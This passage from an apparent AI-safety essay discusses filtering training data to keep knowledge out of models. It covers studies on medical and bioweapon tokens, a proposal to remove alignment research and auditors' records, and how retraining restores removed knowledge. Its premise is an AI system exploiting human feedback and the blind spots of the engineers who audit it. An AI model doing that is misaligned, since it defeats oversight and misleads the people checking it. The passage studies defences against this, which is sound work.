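These designs limit feedback or the reward for using it. Developers can also try to keep knowledge of people out of a system, so that it would need more feedback to find an exploit.

The available experiments filtered other subjects out of training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained a small program to label the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in a collection of educational web pages. In the most thorough version, they replaced each labelled token with a blank marker and did not train the language model to predict it.

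With this filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was far less effective, and the resulting model matched one trained on unfiltered data with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little knowledge of biology, but the researchers measured no loss in other sciences or the humanities. Filtering was more effective for larger models.

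Work on dangerous biology supports the same conclusion. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models, with and without filtering the data, on 500 billion tokens of general text and another 50 billion that included more specialist material. EleutherAI's summary reports that the best filters brought scores on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons close to chance, without noticeably reducing unrelated knowledge. Anthropic has also scored training documents for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and retrained a model from scratch. It says that how precisely such filtering can target harmful information is an open question.

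Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove from training data than knowledge of medicine. A filter can find sales manuals and psychology textbooks, but novels, court reports and arguments on forums also show what persuades people. Even in physics papers, authors try to convince reviewers. Rathi and Radford note that models can learn from short passages in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford also warn that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without directly containing knowledge of it.

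A narrower filter may be more practical. A forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes removing documents about how AI models work and how developers detect dangerous ones. According to the post, a system with no knowledge would be safe but useless, whereas removing only these topics could make systems much safer with almost no loss of general ability. For the transit designer, this would mean removing past audits, the team's guidelines and the engineers' emails. The training data would still cover how to persuade people in general, but not what these engineers tend to overlook.

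Kumar and Garrabrant take the stricter view that, to the extent that modelling people is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. But they point out that without such a model, a system can't work out what people mean by a vague request. Someone has to turn a useful task into a precise one that doesn't depend on human preferences, and precise objectives usually leave out things people care about. Even if a system can prove theorems or design molecules without knowing anything about people, someone still has to work out how to use those results to improve people's lives.

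Developers may still be able to control how a system handles a subject that was filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. After further training, the model with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary questions. Developers might similarly train a system that knows little about persuasion to decline requests for it.

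Retraining can restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the training data of one of their largest models, then trained it on medical text. It caught up with an unfiltered model, though it needed about 13 times as much text as a model treated with a standard method for making models forget. If developers filter a system's original training data and later train it on logs of its conversations with users, they may give it back the knowledge they removed.
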